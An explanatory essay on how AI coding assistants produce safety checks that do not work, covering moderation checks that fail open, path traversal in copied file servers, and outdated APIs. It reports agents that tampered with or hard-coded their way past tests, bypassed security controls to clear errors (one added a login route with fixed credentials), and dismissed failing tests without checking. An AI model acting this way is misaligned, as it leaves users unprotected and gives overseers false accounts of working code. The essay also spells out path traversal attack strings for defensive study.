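# How Coding Assistants Write Safety Checks That Do Not Work

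## What makes a safety check work or fail

A safety check is code that should stop a program from doing something harmful. For example, a login page compares a password with a stored record before it lets a user into an account. Before a chatbot answers a message, it sends the message to a moderation service, which is a model that classifies text or images as harmful or acceptable. Letting the user in and answering the message are guarded actions, meaning actions a check should allow or stop.

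A safety check that stops nothing can look almost exactly like one that works. The program runs, and ordinary users notice nothing, because the fault shows only when somebody tries what the check was meant to prevent. Programmers wrote useless checks long before AI, but coding assistants (AI systems that write or change code) now build entire applications, often for people who never read the code.

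### How a coding assistant writes code

The language model inside a coding assistant learns first from text that people wrote. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes this process for a coding model that anyone can download. The team used source code in 370 programming languages from the hosting site GitHub and pages from Common Crawl, an archive of the public web, up to 30 September 2025. A model learns from this material to predict what comes next in a file. It is therefore likely to write code that many people have published, even though popularity is a poor guide to whether a safety check works.

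Later stages push the model towards code that runs. The Qwen Team fine-tuned it on recorded examples of agents solving programming tasks and then used reinforcement learning. In this step, the model writes a program, a machine runs it against unit tests (short programs that compare the actual result with the expected one), and training makes the kind of output that passed more likely. Models also wrote the unit tests, and the team kept those on which independently generated solutions agreed most. A test that required a safeguard most solutions leave out would probably be discarded, though this is an inference from the method, not a measured result. The team also set tasks in writing secure code and repairing vulnerabilities, and it checked security when verifying the results, so the reward accounts for security on some tasks.

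*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026), which describes another coding model, counts a patch (a set of changes to existing code) as correct if and only if it passes all the validation tests. The team found this rule too lenient for choosing training examples, because some attempts that passed relied on hard-coded behaviour or tampering with the tests. It therefore added a score for how the model had worked, including how well it verified its changes.

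Early coding assistants only completed a line or a function. Current ones are agents, which edit files and run commands in a loop. In the example in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to fix failing tests runs them, reads the error output, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle for Codex. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the simplest kind of loop stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context.

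In this loop, the agent relies heavily on visible signs of trouble, such as an error message or a failing test. A misspelled function name crashes the program on its first run, and the agent reads the message and corrects the name. A forgotten safety check doesn't cause a crash, so there is no error message to prompt a fix. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a study from the compliance company Vanta, gives the example of a cloud storage area created without encryption, which "behaves exactly like one created with it until somebody looks".

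Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 public web applications that AI agents had written almost entirely, and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities. Only 13 came from fabricated technical assumptions, such as a call to a function that does not exist. The researchers suggest that many such mistakes break the program and get fixed during development, leaving those that cause no obvious failure. In one application, the agent had called an encryption function that does not exist in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript on servers. The surrounding error handling suppressed the error, and the application went on storing secrets without effective encryption. The researchers' explanation is plausible but unmeasured, because an audit of finished applications cannot show how many invented calls the agents wrote and then repaired.

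The loop can also break a working check. Deng and colleagues traced 100 of the vulnerabilities to repairs that cleared a visible error by weakening or bypassing a security control. In one case, the repair cleared an authentication error by adding a second login route with fixed credentials written into the code.

The loop does not reliably correct even ordinary faults. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, extend software features in successive stages, and scored each stage with tests the agents could not see. The agents' own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, barely above the 50.4% for all stages. After a failed stage, the agents overlooked the earlier error in 94.9% of cases. They noticed it in 50 stages and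 repaired it in 34 of those, so the main problem is detection. When a stage ended with one of the agents' own tests failing, they usually dismissed the failure as unrelated or pre-existing, and seldom confirmed that it was. The tasks were ordinary features, so applying these figures to safety checks is an inference, though a missing safeguard is even harder for an agent to notice than a broken feature.

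A fresh attempt does not help much either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared repeated attempts at tasks where coding agents fail without any outward sign, and found that the five wrong patches for a task were nearly identical.

### A chatbot with one check

The short Python program below answers messages with a language model. Before it answers, it should send each message to OpenAI's moderation service.

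```python
from openai import OpenAI

client = OpenAI()

def is_harmful(text):
    verdict = client.moderations.create(
        model="omni-moderation-latest", input=text)
    return verdict.results[0].flagged

def answer(message):
    if is_harmful(message):
        return "Sorry, I can't answer that."
    return generate_reply(message)
```

The guarded action is `generate_reply`, which stands for the call to the language model. The service returns a list of results, and the field `flagged` in the first result is true if the moderation model classifies the text as potentially harmful. For the check to protect anyone, six conditions must hold:

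1. The check exists.
2. Execution reaches it on every route to the guarded action.
3. The call does what its author assumed.
4. It examines the data that the action uses.
5. A negative verdict stops the action.
6. It fails closed: if the check itself breaks, the action does not happen.

This program meets all six as long as nothing else calls `generate_reply`. It meets the last one with no explicit code for it. If the moderation service is down, the client library raises an exception, `answer` ends there, and no reply goes out. Users see an error, which is annoying but safe.

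**The check exists.** If someone deletes the `if` line and the refusal under it, the program runs a little faster, answers every polite message as before, and shows no error. If the function `is_harmful` stays in the file, a reader who searches for "moderation" will still find it and may well conclude that the program checks messages.

**Execution reaches it.** Suppose the owner later asks for voice messages, and the assistant adds a function:

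```python
def answer_voice(recording):
    return generate_reply(transcribe(recording))
```

The old code is unchanged, and any test of `answer` still passes, but spoken messages now skip the check that typed messages have to pass. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in a deployed application, where a new access check left eleven older entry points open.

**The call does what its author assumed.** Replace the last line of `is_harmful` with this:

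```python
    return getattr(verdict, "flagged", False)
```

The line reads the field `flagged` from the response as a whole and falls back to false if the field is absent. According to OpenAI's *Create moderation* reference, the response consists of an identifier, a model name and the results. The field is always absent at that level because the verdict is one level down, inside the results. Every message therefore counts as harmless, though the code still sends a real request to the moderation service each time. If the assistant had written plain `verdict.flagged`, Python would have raised an error on the first run, and the agent loop would probably have fixed the line. The equivalent line in JavaScript raises no error, because a missing field yields `undefined`, which an `if` treats as false.

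This mistake is easy to make because the verdict's location depends on how the developer requests it. A developer can also request moderation scores together with a generated reply. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, the verdict on the user's input is then at `response.moderation.input.flagged` in one of the company's two interfaces for generating text and at `completion.moderation.input.results[0].flagged` in the other.

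**It examines the data that the action uses.** Let users attach a document:

```python
def answer(message, document):
    if is_harmful(message):
        return "Sorry, I can't answer that."
    return generate_reply(message + document)
```

The moderation service receives "please follow the attached instructions" and correctly finds it harmless, but it never receives the instructions. The same problem is less obvious with images. Several of OpenAI's categories, including hate and harassment, cover only text, and the service returns a score of 0 in those categories for an image sent without text. A photograph of a hateful leaflet therefore gets the same hate score as a harmless photograph. OpenAI supplies a separate field that lists the input types each score applies to, but a program can use it to distinguish "examined and harmless" from "not examined" only if the program's author knew to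 check it.

**A negative verdict stops the action.** This version calls the service properly and reads the right field:

```python
    if is_harmful(message):
        log.warning("harmful message")
    return generate_reply(message)
```

If an application only logs a safety check's warnings, the chatbot still answers every request, even when the warnings are accurate. Developers can easily make the same mistake with moderation scores that come with a generated reply, because the model generates the reply whatever the scores are. OpenAI tells developers to review the results before they show the output, and to treat the scores as signals for the application's own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". An application that acts on the scores can still fail if it displays the reply word by word as the model produces it, because the scores arrive only after the full output is available,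 and by then the user has read it.

**It fails closed.** Assistants like to wrap network calls in error handling, which is often good practice:

```python
def is_harmful(text):
    try:
        verdict = client.moderations.create(
            model="omni-moderation-latest", input=text)
        return verdict.results[0].flagged
    except Exception:
        return False
```

The program now fails open, meaning that the action goes through when the check breaks. A time-out lets one message past, while an expired access key lets every message past until somebody happens to test the filter. The handler also hides bugs during development, because any mistake inside the `try` block returns "harmless". A wrong field name that would have crashed the program and alerted the agent now produces no error message. The swallowed encryption failure that Deng and colleagues found happened in the same way,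 when code called an invented function and the error handler suppressed the resulting error.

Some evidence suggests that such handlers are more common in AI-written code. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) used an automatic scanner to search 955 files attributed to AI and 955 by human programmers for code that conceals its own failures. The scanner reported an average of 0.435 high-severity findings per AI file and 0.242 per human file. Parris suspects that training pushes models towards such code because a program that crashes gets a worse rating than one that continues with a degraded result. The comparison does not test this hypothesis, and safety checks are a small part of the error handling that the scanner covered.

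### Telling the failures apart

A missing check is one that the program needs but nobody wrote. An ineffective check is in the code but does not stop the harmful cases it was meant to stop. An unreached check is an ineffective check that execution skips on at least one route to the guarded action. The chatbot without its `if` line and without `is_harmful` has a missing check. The voice function makes the existing check unreached. The remaining four variants have checks that run but are still ineffective.

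The voice function could also be classed as a missing check, since nobody wrote one for that route. When counting failures, it is sensible to call a check unreached if the program contains it but some route bypasses it, because the repair is then to connect a check that already exists. The distinction also affects review, because a reviewer can list the checks in a program and try each one, but finding a missing check requires an independent idea of what the program should contain.

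In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent frameworks on security tasks. They confirmed 170 cases, out of 1,030 runs, in which the code passed its functional checks but still had a security flaw. The agent had left out a necessary control in 48.2% of these cases, applied an insufficient defence in 21.2%, and introduced a new vulnerability in 30.6%. All seven frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the total is limited evidence about current assistants. The split is more interesting, but the "insufficient" group does not exactly match the definition of an ineffective check, since it can also include defences that are only weak.

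A weak check is wired correctly but relies on an inaccurate model. If the moderation model fails to recognise a threat in an unfamiliar dialect, the chatbot answers it, and rewiring the check will not help. Weak and miswired checks look alike from outside because both let the chatbot answer harmful messages, but calling the moderation service directly can tell them apart. If the service flags 80 of 100 harmful messages on its own, a correctly wired chatbot will refuse about 80 of them, while one that reads the wrong field will refuse none. A check can also become weaker without any change to its code. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies built on particular scores may need recalibration, so a fixed threshold may let more harmful messages through after an upgrade.

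A working check that someone later switches off is a different kind of problem. If an operator disables moderation during an outage and forgets to restore it, that is an operational failure, to be addressed through access rights and change records. The distinction is less clear when the coding assistant switches off the check to clear an error while finishing the program. The check has then never worked in the version the user receives, so it makes more sense to count this case with the missing and ineffective checks.

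### The removal test

You can usually tell whether a safety check works by running the program on inputs it should block, with and without the check. If the guarded action happens just as often either way, the check adds no protection for those inputs.

The test inputs should be ones that the moderation service flags when called directly, so that the classifier's quality does not affect the comparison. The test should record whether `generate_reply` ran, since a program can show an apology and still perform the action. The version without the check should replace `is_harmful` with a function that always returns false and leave everything else unchanged. The variant that reads the wrong field in effect always returns false already, so the comparison exposes it immediately.

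| Guarded action with the check | Guarded action without it | What follows for this input |
|---|---|---|
| Does not happen | Happens | The check works |
| Happens | Happens | The check is ineffective |
| Does not happen | Does not happen | Something else stops the action; the check may or may not work |
| Happens | Does not happen | The check itself opens a way through |

The case in the last row is rare, but it does occur. A filter that deletes forbidden words from a text can create a new one by joining the letters on either side of the deleted word.

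Harmless inputs can't distinguish a working safety check from a broken one, because both let them through. Bai and colleagues describe a patch to a program that built a system command from outside input and ran it. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. Its tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

A single batch of typed messages exposes a misread field or an ignored verdict, but it will not find every fault. To find a check that some routes bypass, the tester has to send the same messages by every route, including voice. To find a check on the wrong data, the tester has to put harmful text in each field that the action uses. Finding a check that fails open requires running the test with the moderation service unavailable. A check can pass all of these tests but one, so the results should list the routes and circumstances in which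 it worked.

### Hard cases

Suppose a company also runs a filter on the gateway in front of the chatbot. Harmful messages never reach `answer`, so removing the moderation call changes nothing. The comparison cannot show whether the chatbot's check is a sound second defence or broken. The "but-for" test of causation in law has a similar problem. Under that test, a defendant's act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, which gives odd answers when two causes would each have been enough.

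The remedy is to test with both defences on, each one alone, and neither. If harmful messages get an answer with neither defence and no answer with the moderation check alone, that check works. The extra runs are worthwhile because a team that only removes one defence at a time could find each one superfluous and delete both. Some redundant defences duplicate protection that someone else provides, as when code requests encryption on cloud storage that the provider already encrypts by default. It then matters whether the provider's protection will still be in place after the program moves.

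Settings cause a different problem. An assistant may write the moderation call like this:

```python
    if settings.moderation_enabled and is_harmful(message):
```

If `moderation_enabled` is false by default, the removal test will correctly show that the check is ineffective on a fresh installation and works once somebody turns the setting on. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* describes a real example in which Claude Opus 5 wrote the configuration for a database. If the environment is "production", a final copy of the data is saved before the database is deleted, but the environment defaults to "dev", where deletion discards everything. Production was safe, and the model had documented the behaviour.

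A test has to cover the program together with its settings. The default settings need their own test, because someone who deploys an application without reading the code will probably use them. A check that is off by default is not necessarily a fault. For example, losing a throwaway development database harms nobody, and a chatbot that only its developer can open has no public users to protect. The check counts as unreached when its setting is off and the action it guards can do harm.

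The hardest case concerns the condition that a check should fail closed. A text service for people in a mental health crisis might moderate messages to keep abusers out. If the moderation service stopped responding, a chatbot that fails closed would leave every caller without an answer. A chatbot that kept answering would behave the same with or without its check during the outage, so the removal test would show no difference. The check would then fail by the six conditions, even though the people who run the service may have wanted the chatbot to keep answering.

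A rough calculation shows what they would have to believe. Let *p* be the share of messages that are harmful, *h* the harm from answering one of those, and *c* the harm from leaving a legitimate message unanswered. Failing open does less damage when

*p* × *h* < (1 − *p*) × *c*.

If one message in a thousand is harmful, failing closed is the better policy only if answering a harmful message is more than about a thousand times worse than ignoring a person in distress. This is a strong reason for a crisis line to fail open. It doesn't apply to a chatbot that recommends films, because *c*, the harm of ignoring a user, is close to zero. The case for failing open is also weaker when an attacker can cause the outage, for instance by flooding the moderation service with requests, because *p*, the share of messages that are harmful, may then be far higher than usual.

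The same service shows that a program can stop an action and still reply to the user. One of OpenAI's moderation categories covers messages in which people express an intention to harm themselves. Refusing every flagged message would turn away the people who most need a reply, so the program should bring in a human counsellor when a message is flagged in that category.

Failing closed is therefore a sensible default, though people may depart from it for a reason. Parris allows for this and does not treat every scanner finding as a defect. A deliberate departure usually covers time-outs but not an expired key or a misread response, alerts someone, and has a recorded reason. The handler that turns every exception into "harmless" has none of these features, and nobody can tell from the code whether anyone decided that the check should fail open.

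## How flawed example code reaches generated code

A mistake that thousands of programmers have published can become a language model's normal way of doing a task. The best-documented case is a small web server. *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues, 2025) traces one insecure version from a 2010 snippet, through 1,756 exploitable projects, to the programs chatbots write when asked for such a server.

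### A folder that does not confine

The server runs on Node.js and sends visitors the files in one folder, such as the pictures on a website. In simplified form:

```javascript
import fs from "node:fs";
import http from "node:http";
import path from "node:path";
import url from "node:url";

http.createServer((request, response) => {
  const wanted = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
  const file = path.join(process.cwd(), wanted);
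  response.end(fs.readFileSync(file));
}).listen(8080);
```

Suppose the program runs in the folder `/home/myapp`. A visitor who asks for `/photo.png` gets `/home/myapp/photo.png`, as intended. But in a file path, two dots mean "the folder above". If a visitor asks for `/../../etc/passwd`, `path.join` combines the parts into `/home/myapp/../../etc/passwd` and resolves the dots. Each pair cancels one folder, which leaves `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts on a Unix-like system, and the server sends that file.

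Security specialists call this attack path traversal. An attacker can also use it to fetch `/proc/self/environ`, which holds the program's environment variables, and these often include passwords and access keys. A request for `/dev/urandom`, a file that never ends, can crash the server because the code tries to load the whole file into memory before sending it.

The guarded action here is reading the file, and the program has no check in front of it. It is easy to mistake `path.join` for one, because its first argument is the public folder, but the function only computes a path. Two more lines, placed after the join, would compare the result with the folder:

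```javascript
  if (!file.startsWith(process.cwd() + path.sep))
    return response.writeHead(403).end();
```

`path.sep` is the slash after the folder's name. Without it, the check would also accept `/home/myapp-backup/keys.txt`, which starts with `/home/myapp`. The security company Miggo's *CVE 2023 26111* describes this mistake in node-static, a package for serving files, whose `startsWith` check let visitors into neighbouring folders with similar names.

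Python programmers make the same error. Gradio, a Python library for building web interfaces to AI models, joined the requested path to its working folder and served whatever file was at the resulting path. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) shows a correction that resolves the path first and then checks whether it is still inside the folder.

### How the snippet spread

The oldest copy Akhoundali and colleagues found is a 2010 Gist, a snippet shared on GitHub. It has 543 stars, and other users have copied it 204 times. In 2012 a developer commented that the code was vulnerable. Another said so in 2014, and somebody tested the code and replied that it was safe. The same exchange happened again in 2018.

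By then the code had spread. A version appeared in Mozilla's community-written developer documentation in 2015 and was not corrected until 2022. In late 2015 the code also reached Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, on a page since viewed more than 758,000 times. Users edited that answer several times without fixing the flaw. In another Stack Overflow thread, a developer suspected the vulnerability but could not confirm it, so the code passed as safe. Several Node.js courses taught the pattern, and one of the vulnerable projects belonged to a web development course at a leading American university.

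The people who tested the code and called it safe had probably seen the attack fail. A web browser simplifies an address before sending it, so `/../../etc/passwd` becomes `/etc/passwd`. The server then looks for `/home/myapp/etc/passwd` and finds nothing. The command-line program curl does the same unless the user adds the option `--path-as-is`. Only the tester's own software stopped the attack, and an attacker can use other software. Akhoundali and colleagues believe this is the main reason the misunderstanding lasted 15 years. They did not interview the commenters, but the explanation fits the comments well.

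To find out how far the pattern had spread, the team searched GitHub for its keywords and collected files from 40,546 projects. A scanner that examines code without running it flagged 8,397 files as vulnerable. The team's system could start 4,489 of these, each in an isolated container. It put a file with random content outside the folder the server was meant to share, then requested that file using a list of attack addresses. In 1,756 cases the server returned the file, nearly always for an address that used plain dots and slashes.

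The count of 1,756 vulnerable projects is a minimum. The team confirmed them with working attacks, which leave little room for false alarms, while GitHub's search returns only part of the matching code and the team did not count copies of vulnerable projects. The team also tested by hand the 30 most popular projects that had not started automatically, and nine were vulnerable. The harm is harder to judge, because some maintainers replied that they used the server only for development or testing. Of the 464 projects that received a full report, 63 fixed the flaw.

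### What the chatbots wrote

The team then asked chatbots to write a static file server without third-party libraries, ran the programs and attacked them. It tested eight chatbots or chatbot modes, including GPT-3.5 and three modes of Copilot, and gave each ten attempts.

| Request | Exploitable programs out of 80 |
|---|---|
| A file server, with no mention of security | 76 |
| A follow-up in the same conversation: make it secure | 42 |
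| A secure file server from the start | 56 |

Asking for security helped, but more than half of the programs still exposed files. Asking in a follow-up request worked better than asking at the outset, perhaps because the model had a finished program to inspect, though the experiment did not test this. The difference is also less certain than it appears, because the results depend heavily on which chatbots were tested. GPT-3.5 and Copilot's "balanced" mode never produced a secure program under any of the three requests, so the 80 programs are not 80 independent trials.

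Inability to write the missing check does not fully explain why assistants leave it out. When the team asked GPT-4 in general terms to fix path traversal in the vulnerable projects, its patches were erratic and some introduced new security flaws. The researchers then chose the fix themselves and told the model to reject any request whose path contains two dots. With that instruction, GPT-4 produced patches that passed the team's automatic tests for 1,600 projects. The check must run after the path is decoded, however. In five projects, the successful attack encoded the dots and slashes as `%2e%2e%2f`, so a search for literal dots before decoding would have found none.

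GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on models of 2026. Repeating it would take little effort, and the result could well be different. Models have improved in general, and Node.js has a newer URL parser that replaces the deprecated `url.parse` and removes plain dot sequences by itself. A program that uses it resists the simplest path traversal attack even if the programmer never considered the risk.

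More recent studies still find path traversal in generated code. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes snippets that did not validate the file name and others that checked only its extension, which would let through `/../../private/contract.pdf`. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), path traversal made up 16.8% of the weaknesses in generated Python. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports it in scripts meant for people who do not code, including one that moved files to whatever folder a configuration file specified. These studies do not show how often current models write the file server from 2010.

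Broader tests also suggest that the problem persists. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a test of four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 200 tasks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to provoke. Checkmarx, a security company, paid for the study and said it had not designed the tests. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the pass rate in tests by Veracode, another security company, barely changed in a year across more than 100 models. In October, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) put Claude and GPT-6 at the top of a ranking in which failures remained common. None of these figures is about file servers, and the older chatbots' 95% failure rate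 should not be quoted as a fact about current assistants.

### Tutorials and forum answers

Programmers copied flawed examples long before they had chatbots. For *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery* (2017), Unruh, Shastry and colleagues entered six phrases such as "php search form" into Google and read the first five results for each. Nine of the 30 tutorials contained vulnerable code. Six allowed SQL injection, in which a visitor's text becomes part of a database command, and three allowed cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text runs as code in other people's browsers.

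The team then searched 64,415 PHP projects for code with the same structure as the flawed examples. It found 820 matches and confirmed 117 vulnerabilities among them, but only eight were replicas of tutorial code. One search based on an SQL injection example also found a path traversal flaw, because code with either flaw passes a visitor's input straight to a sensitive function. Unruh and colleagues call the link between tutorials and vulnerabilities "substantial, if not causal". The eight replicas show that copying happens, but the other 109 could equally have come from programmers who arrived at the same short solution on their own.

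Stack Overflow has similar problems. In *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2024) examined 400 posts about encryption in Java, chosen mainly for being recent or popular. In 327 of them (82%), the code broke at least one of 13 security rules, for instance by writing the secret key into the program.

Such percentages hold only for the date they were measured, because users keep editing their answers. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six earlier security studies of the site with newer data. Four gave significantly different results, and only the findings of the two on Java cryptography still held. A language model may have learned from an answer that somebody has since corrected, or from one that was never corrected, like the file server example.

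In 2022, soon after the first coding assistants appeared, researchers at New York University tested GitHub Copilot, which then completed code as the programmer typed. The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026) puts the share of vulnerable code in that study at roughly 40% to 45%, and gives the same range for later work from Stanford and Veracode. This agreement means less than it seems to, because the Stanford study observed developers who used an assistant, while Veracode tested the models directly.

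*Just another copy and paste?* (Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams, 2024) provides some evidence of where the flaws come from, which a high flaw rate alone does not show. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the text of Stack Overflow questions about security and compared its code with the human answers. Across 108 pairs of Java snippets, a scanner found 248 vulnerabilities in the model's code and 302 in the human code. The most common kinds were the same in both, led by outdated encryption and weak hash functions. But after repeats within a snippet were removed, only 25% of the vulnerabilities appeared in both versions. The model evidently did not reproduce the published answer to each question, though it made many of the same kinds of mistakes as the people who wrote the answers.

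### Did the models learn it from the examples?

The argument that public examples led the chatbots to write insecure file servers has four premises: the flawed pattern is common in those examples, models learned it from them, models produce it by default, and models produce it even when asked for safe code. Akhoundali and colleagues inferred the second premise and measured the other three, at least in part.

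The pattern is known to occur many times, but its frequency relative to correct code is less certain. That relative frequency matters because a model learns what usually comes next. Only about 4% of the files with the right keywords proved exploitable, but many of the others may not have been file servers at all, and nobody counted how many servers in the collection had a proper check.

It is plausible that models learned the pattern from these sources, because the snippet was on both GitHub and the public web, and model developers train on both, as the Qwen Team describes for its own model. But Akhoundali and colleagues did not examine the chatbots' training data, and they cannot tell whether the GitHub projects or the tutorials mattered more. They write in one place that the chatbots "have learned" the pattern and in another that it only seems to have poisoned them. The second, more cautious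 wording is better. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the pattern, then compare the servers they write. None of the teams mentioned above did this.

The team's attacks on 240 programs support the remaining premises, which are about what the chatbots write with and without a request for security. This evidence is strong for those chatbots and that one task.

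A good rival explanation is that the insecure server is the shortest one that works. Someone asking for a file server describes the files it should send and doesn't mention requests it should refuse. A model trained on the documentation for `path.join` and `readFileSync`, but never on the snippet, might write the same ten lines. Training that rewards code for passing ordinary tests would not discourage this, because the insecure server passes them. This explanation also accounts for the 109 PHP flaws that were not copies and the small overlap that Hamer and colleagues found.

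Another possible explanation is that the model left out a check nobody had requested. This fits the 76 insecure programs out of 80 about as well as copying does. It fits slightly less well with the 56 out of 80 that were insecure when users asked for a secure server, since the model should then have added the check. Copying could explain this result better, because public sources contain both the flawed code and repeated assurances that it is safe. However, a model that knows little about path traversal would fail in the same way whatever its sources.

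Researchers could separate the two explanations with easier experiments. They could search the generated programs for details of the 2010 snippet that the task does not require, such as its variable names or port number. They could also choose tasks where the shortest solution is equally insecure but most public examples include the check. If models failed just as often on those tasks, the examples would not be the main cause. The answer matters because removing bad snippets from the training data would help against copying but do little for a model that leaves out every check the prompt does not request.

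One experiment did change a model's training and then measure its code, though not with flawed examples. In *SoK*, a survey of security research on AI and code with its own experiments, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model further on 2,000 online comments that contained no code. Two automatic checkers reported problems in the model's code at a combined rate of 20.3% after eight passes over toxic comments, against 15.5% after the same training on harmless comments. Nearly all of the difference came from Pylint, a general checker of code quality. Bandit, which looks specifically for security flaws, reported a rate of 2.7% in both cases. The experiment therefore suggests that the general quality of a model's code can get worse without any bad code to learn from, but it does not show the same for security.

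### Flawed code in the prompt

Wu and colleagues tested whether models copy flaws from code they are shown, using 200 C and C++ functions that each had a known vulnerability and a later repair. They showed six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, either the vulnerable or the repaired version of a function and asked for a new function in the same style that solved a different problem. A language model then judged whether the new function had the same type of vulnerability.

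It found the vulnerability in 48.7% of the functions that followed a flawed example and in 45.4% of those that followed a repaired one. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the six models. The researchers report similar results with three other prompts, including one that told the model to mirror the example's input validation and error handling exactly. They conclude that models do not learn vulnerabilities from a single example in the prompt.

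The experiment rules out wholesale copying, but it could have missed a moderate effect. With 200 functions in each group, a difference of less than about ten percentage points would usually not reach significance for a single model. All six models did slightly worse after the flawed example, which would be surprising if the example had no influence. However, their results are not independent because the models shared the same functions.

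The judge is a bigger problem. If it recognises a share *t* of the flawed functions and wrongly flags a share *f* of the sound ones, then

observed difference = (*t* − *f*) × true difference.

In a separate test on functions from the same collection, Wu and colleagues found that language models were poor at telling vulnerable code from sound code, scoring 0.61 to 0.66 out of 1. If the judge was right 65% of the time on both vulnerable and sound functions, then *t* − *f* is 0.3, and an observed difference of 3.3 points would correspond to a true difference of 11. The judge may have been more accurate, because the researchers told it which type of vulnerability to look for, but its errors would still have made the two groups look more alike.

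Even a true effect close to zero would not refute the claim that models learn insecure patterns in training. Training adjusts a model's weights over a huge number of examples. If many of them show a Node.js file server with the same unprotected join, a request for such a server can later be enough to make the model reproduce that join. An example in the prompt does not change the weights, and in this experiment it was a single example from a different task. A missing length check in a function that decodes images has no obvious counterpart in one that sorts names, so the model has to fall back on what it learned in training. Wu and colleagues suggest something similar when they attribute the vulnerabilities in both groups to entrenched behaviour.

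Copying is far more likely when the flawed code is part of the task. Firouzi and Ghafari gave GPT-3.5 100 Stack Overflow questions about encryption, each from a post with at least one security violation. The model repeated almost every violation from the questions in its answers. Asking explicitly for a secure solution removed the violations in 42 cases, and pointing to the exact line removed them in another 26. The model was much older than those in the other experiment, but the task probably contributed just as much to the copying. Somebody who asks why a decryption call fails wants that call repaired, so a helpful answer leaves the rest of the program alone, including any hard-coded secret key.

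A coding agent's everyday work is more like these questions than like the C functions. An agent that adds a page to an application with twenty existing pages will usually follow their structure. If none of those pages checks who is making the request, the new page may well lack the check too, though neither experiment measured this.

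## Outdated and invented APIs in safety code

Some of the code that models learn from was correct when published but no longer works. Most programs use libraries and online services through APIs, the sets of functions or web requests that those libraries and services offer. Maintainers keep changing these APIs. When they want programmers to stop using a function, they usually mark it as deprecated, and they may remove it later.

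Until late 2023, a Python program sent a message to OpenAI's moderation service like this:

```python
response = openai.Moderation.create(input=text)
```

OpenAI then released version 1.0 of its Python library, in which this line raises an error. The replacement is `client.moderations.create`, which the chatbot shown earlier uses. The library keeps changing after a model's training ends, so a model trained before version 1.0 has no examples of the replacement in its training data. The training data of a later model probably contains both, because the old line remains in tutorials and abandoned projects, often without a note that it is out of date.

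### How often models write outdated calls

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, measured this problem in seven models, including GPT-3.5. They listed 145 pairs of deprecated and replacement APIs from eight Python libraries. In public code they found 9,022 functions that used a deprecated API and 19,103 that used a replacement. They cut each function off just before the API call and had the models continue the code.

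Most continuations used neither API from the pair. Of those that used one, 25% to 38% used the deprecated API. This rate tended to be higher for larger models. In the CodeGen family, it rose from 24.9% for the smallest model to 34.2% for the largest.

The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of prompts. The models chose the deprecated API in 70% to 90% of cases when the prompt came from an outdated function, but in only 9% to 18% when it came from an up-to-date one. About 32% of the prompts came from outdated functions, so a model that matched the age of the surrounding code would choose the deprecated API roughly 32% of the time. The overall range of 25% to 38% is therefore a poor estimate of what a programmer would see in practice. An assistant working in an old codebase tends to keep using old calls. This tendency also explains much of the difference between the CodeGen models, because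 the largest one followed outdated code more closely than the smallest.

The models had particular trouble when a function moved without otherwise changing. PyTorch, a machine learning library, replaced `torch.lstsq` with `torch.linalg.lstsq`, and the code around the call can look the same either way. For PyTorch, the models chose the deprecated API about 50% to 70% of the time.

Newer models do much better, though they still confuse versions. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of PyTorch and two other scientific libraries. The models had to choose functions and recall their parameters, and the researchers compared APIs that had stayed the same across versions with APIs that had changed.

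| Model | Average score, unchanged APIs | Average score, changed APIs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |

Telling a model which version the project used did not improve its score. The models rarely picked a function that was missing from the requested version, because they fell back on familiar functions that work in most versions. They had more trouble when they had to write out a function's parameters from memory, where generally 6% to 14% of their answers were for a different version.

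The models in this test had no tools, whereas a coding agent can look up documentation. Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent looks it up only when it detects a gap in its knowledge, and an old call that still runs does not reveal such a gap. Documentation also does not fully solve the problem. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when older models were given full documentation of an API change, only 66% of the programs that adopted the change ran.

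Code that runs can still use outdated APIs. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) included tasks that a model could solve with either a current API or a deprecated one that still worked. On tasks that involved moving code to a new version, one adapted model passed 80.5% if both answers counted, but 50.0% if only the current API did.

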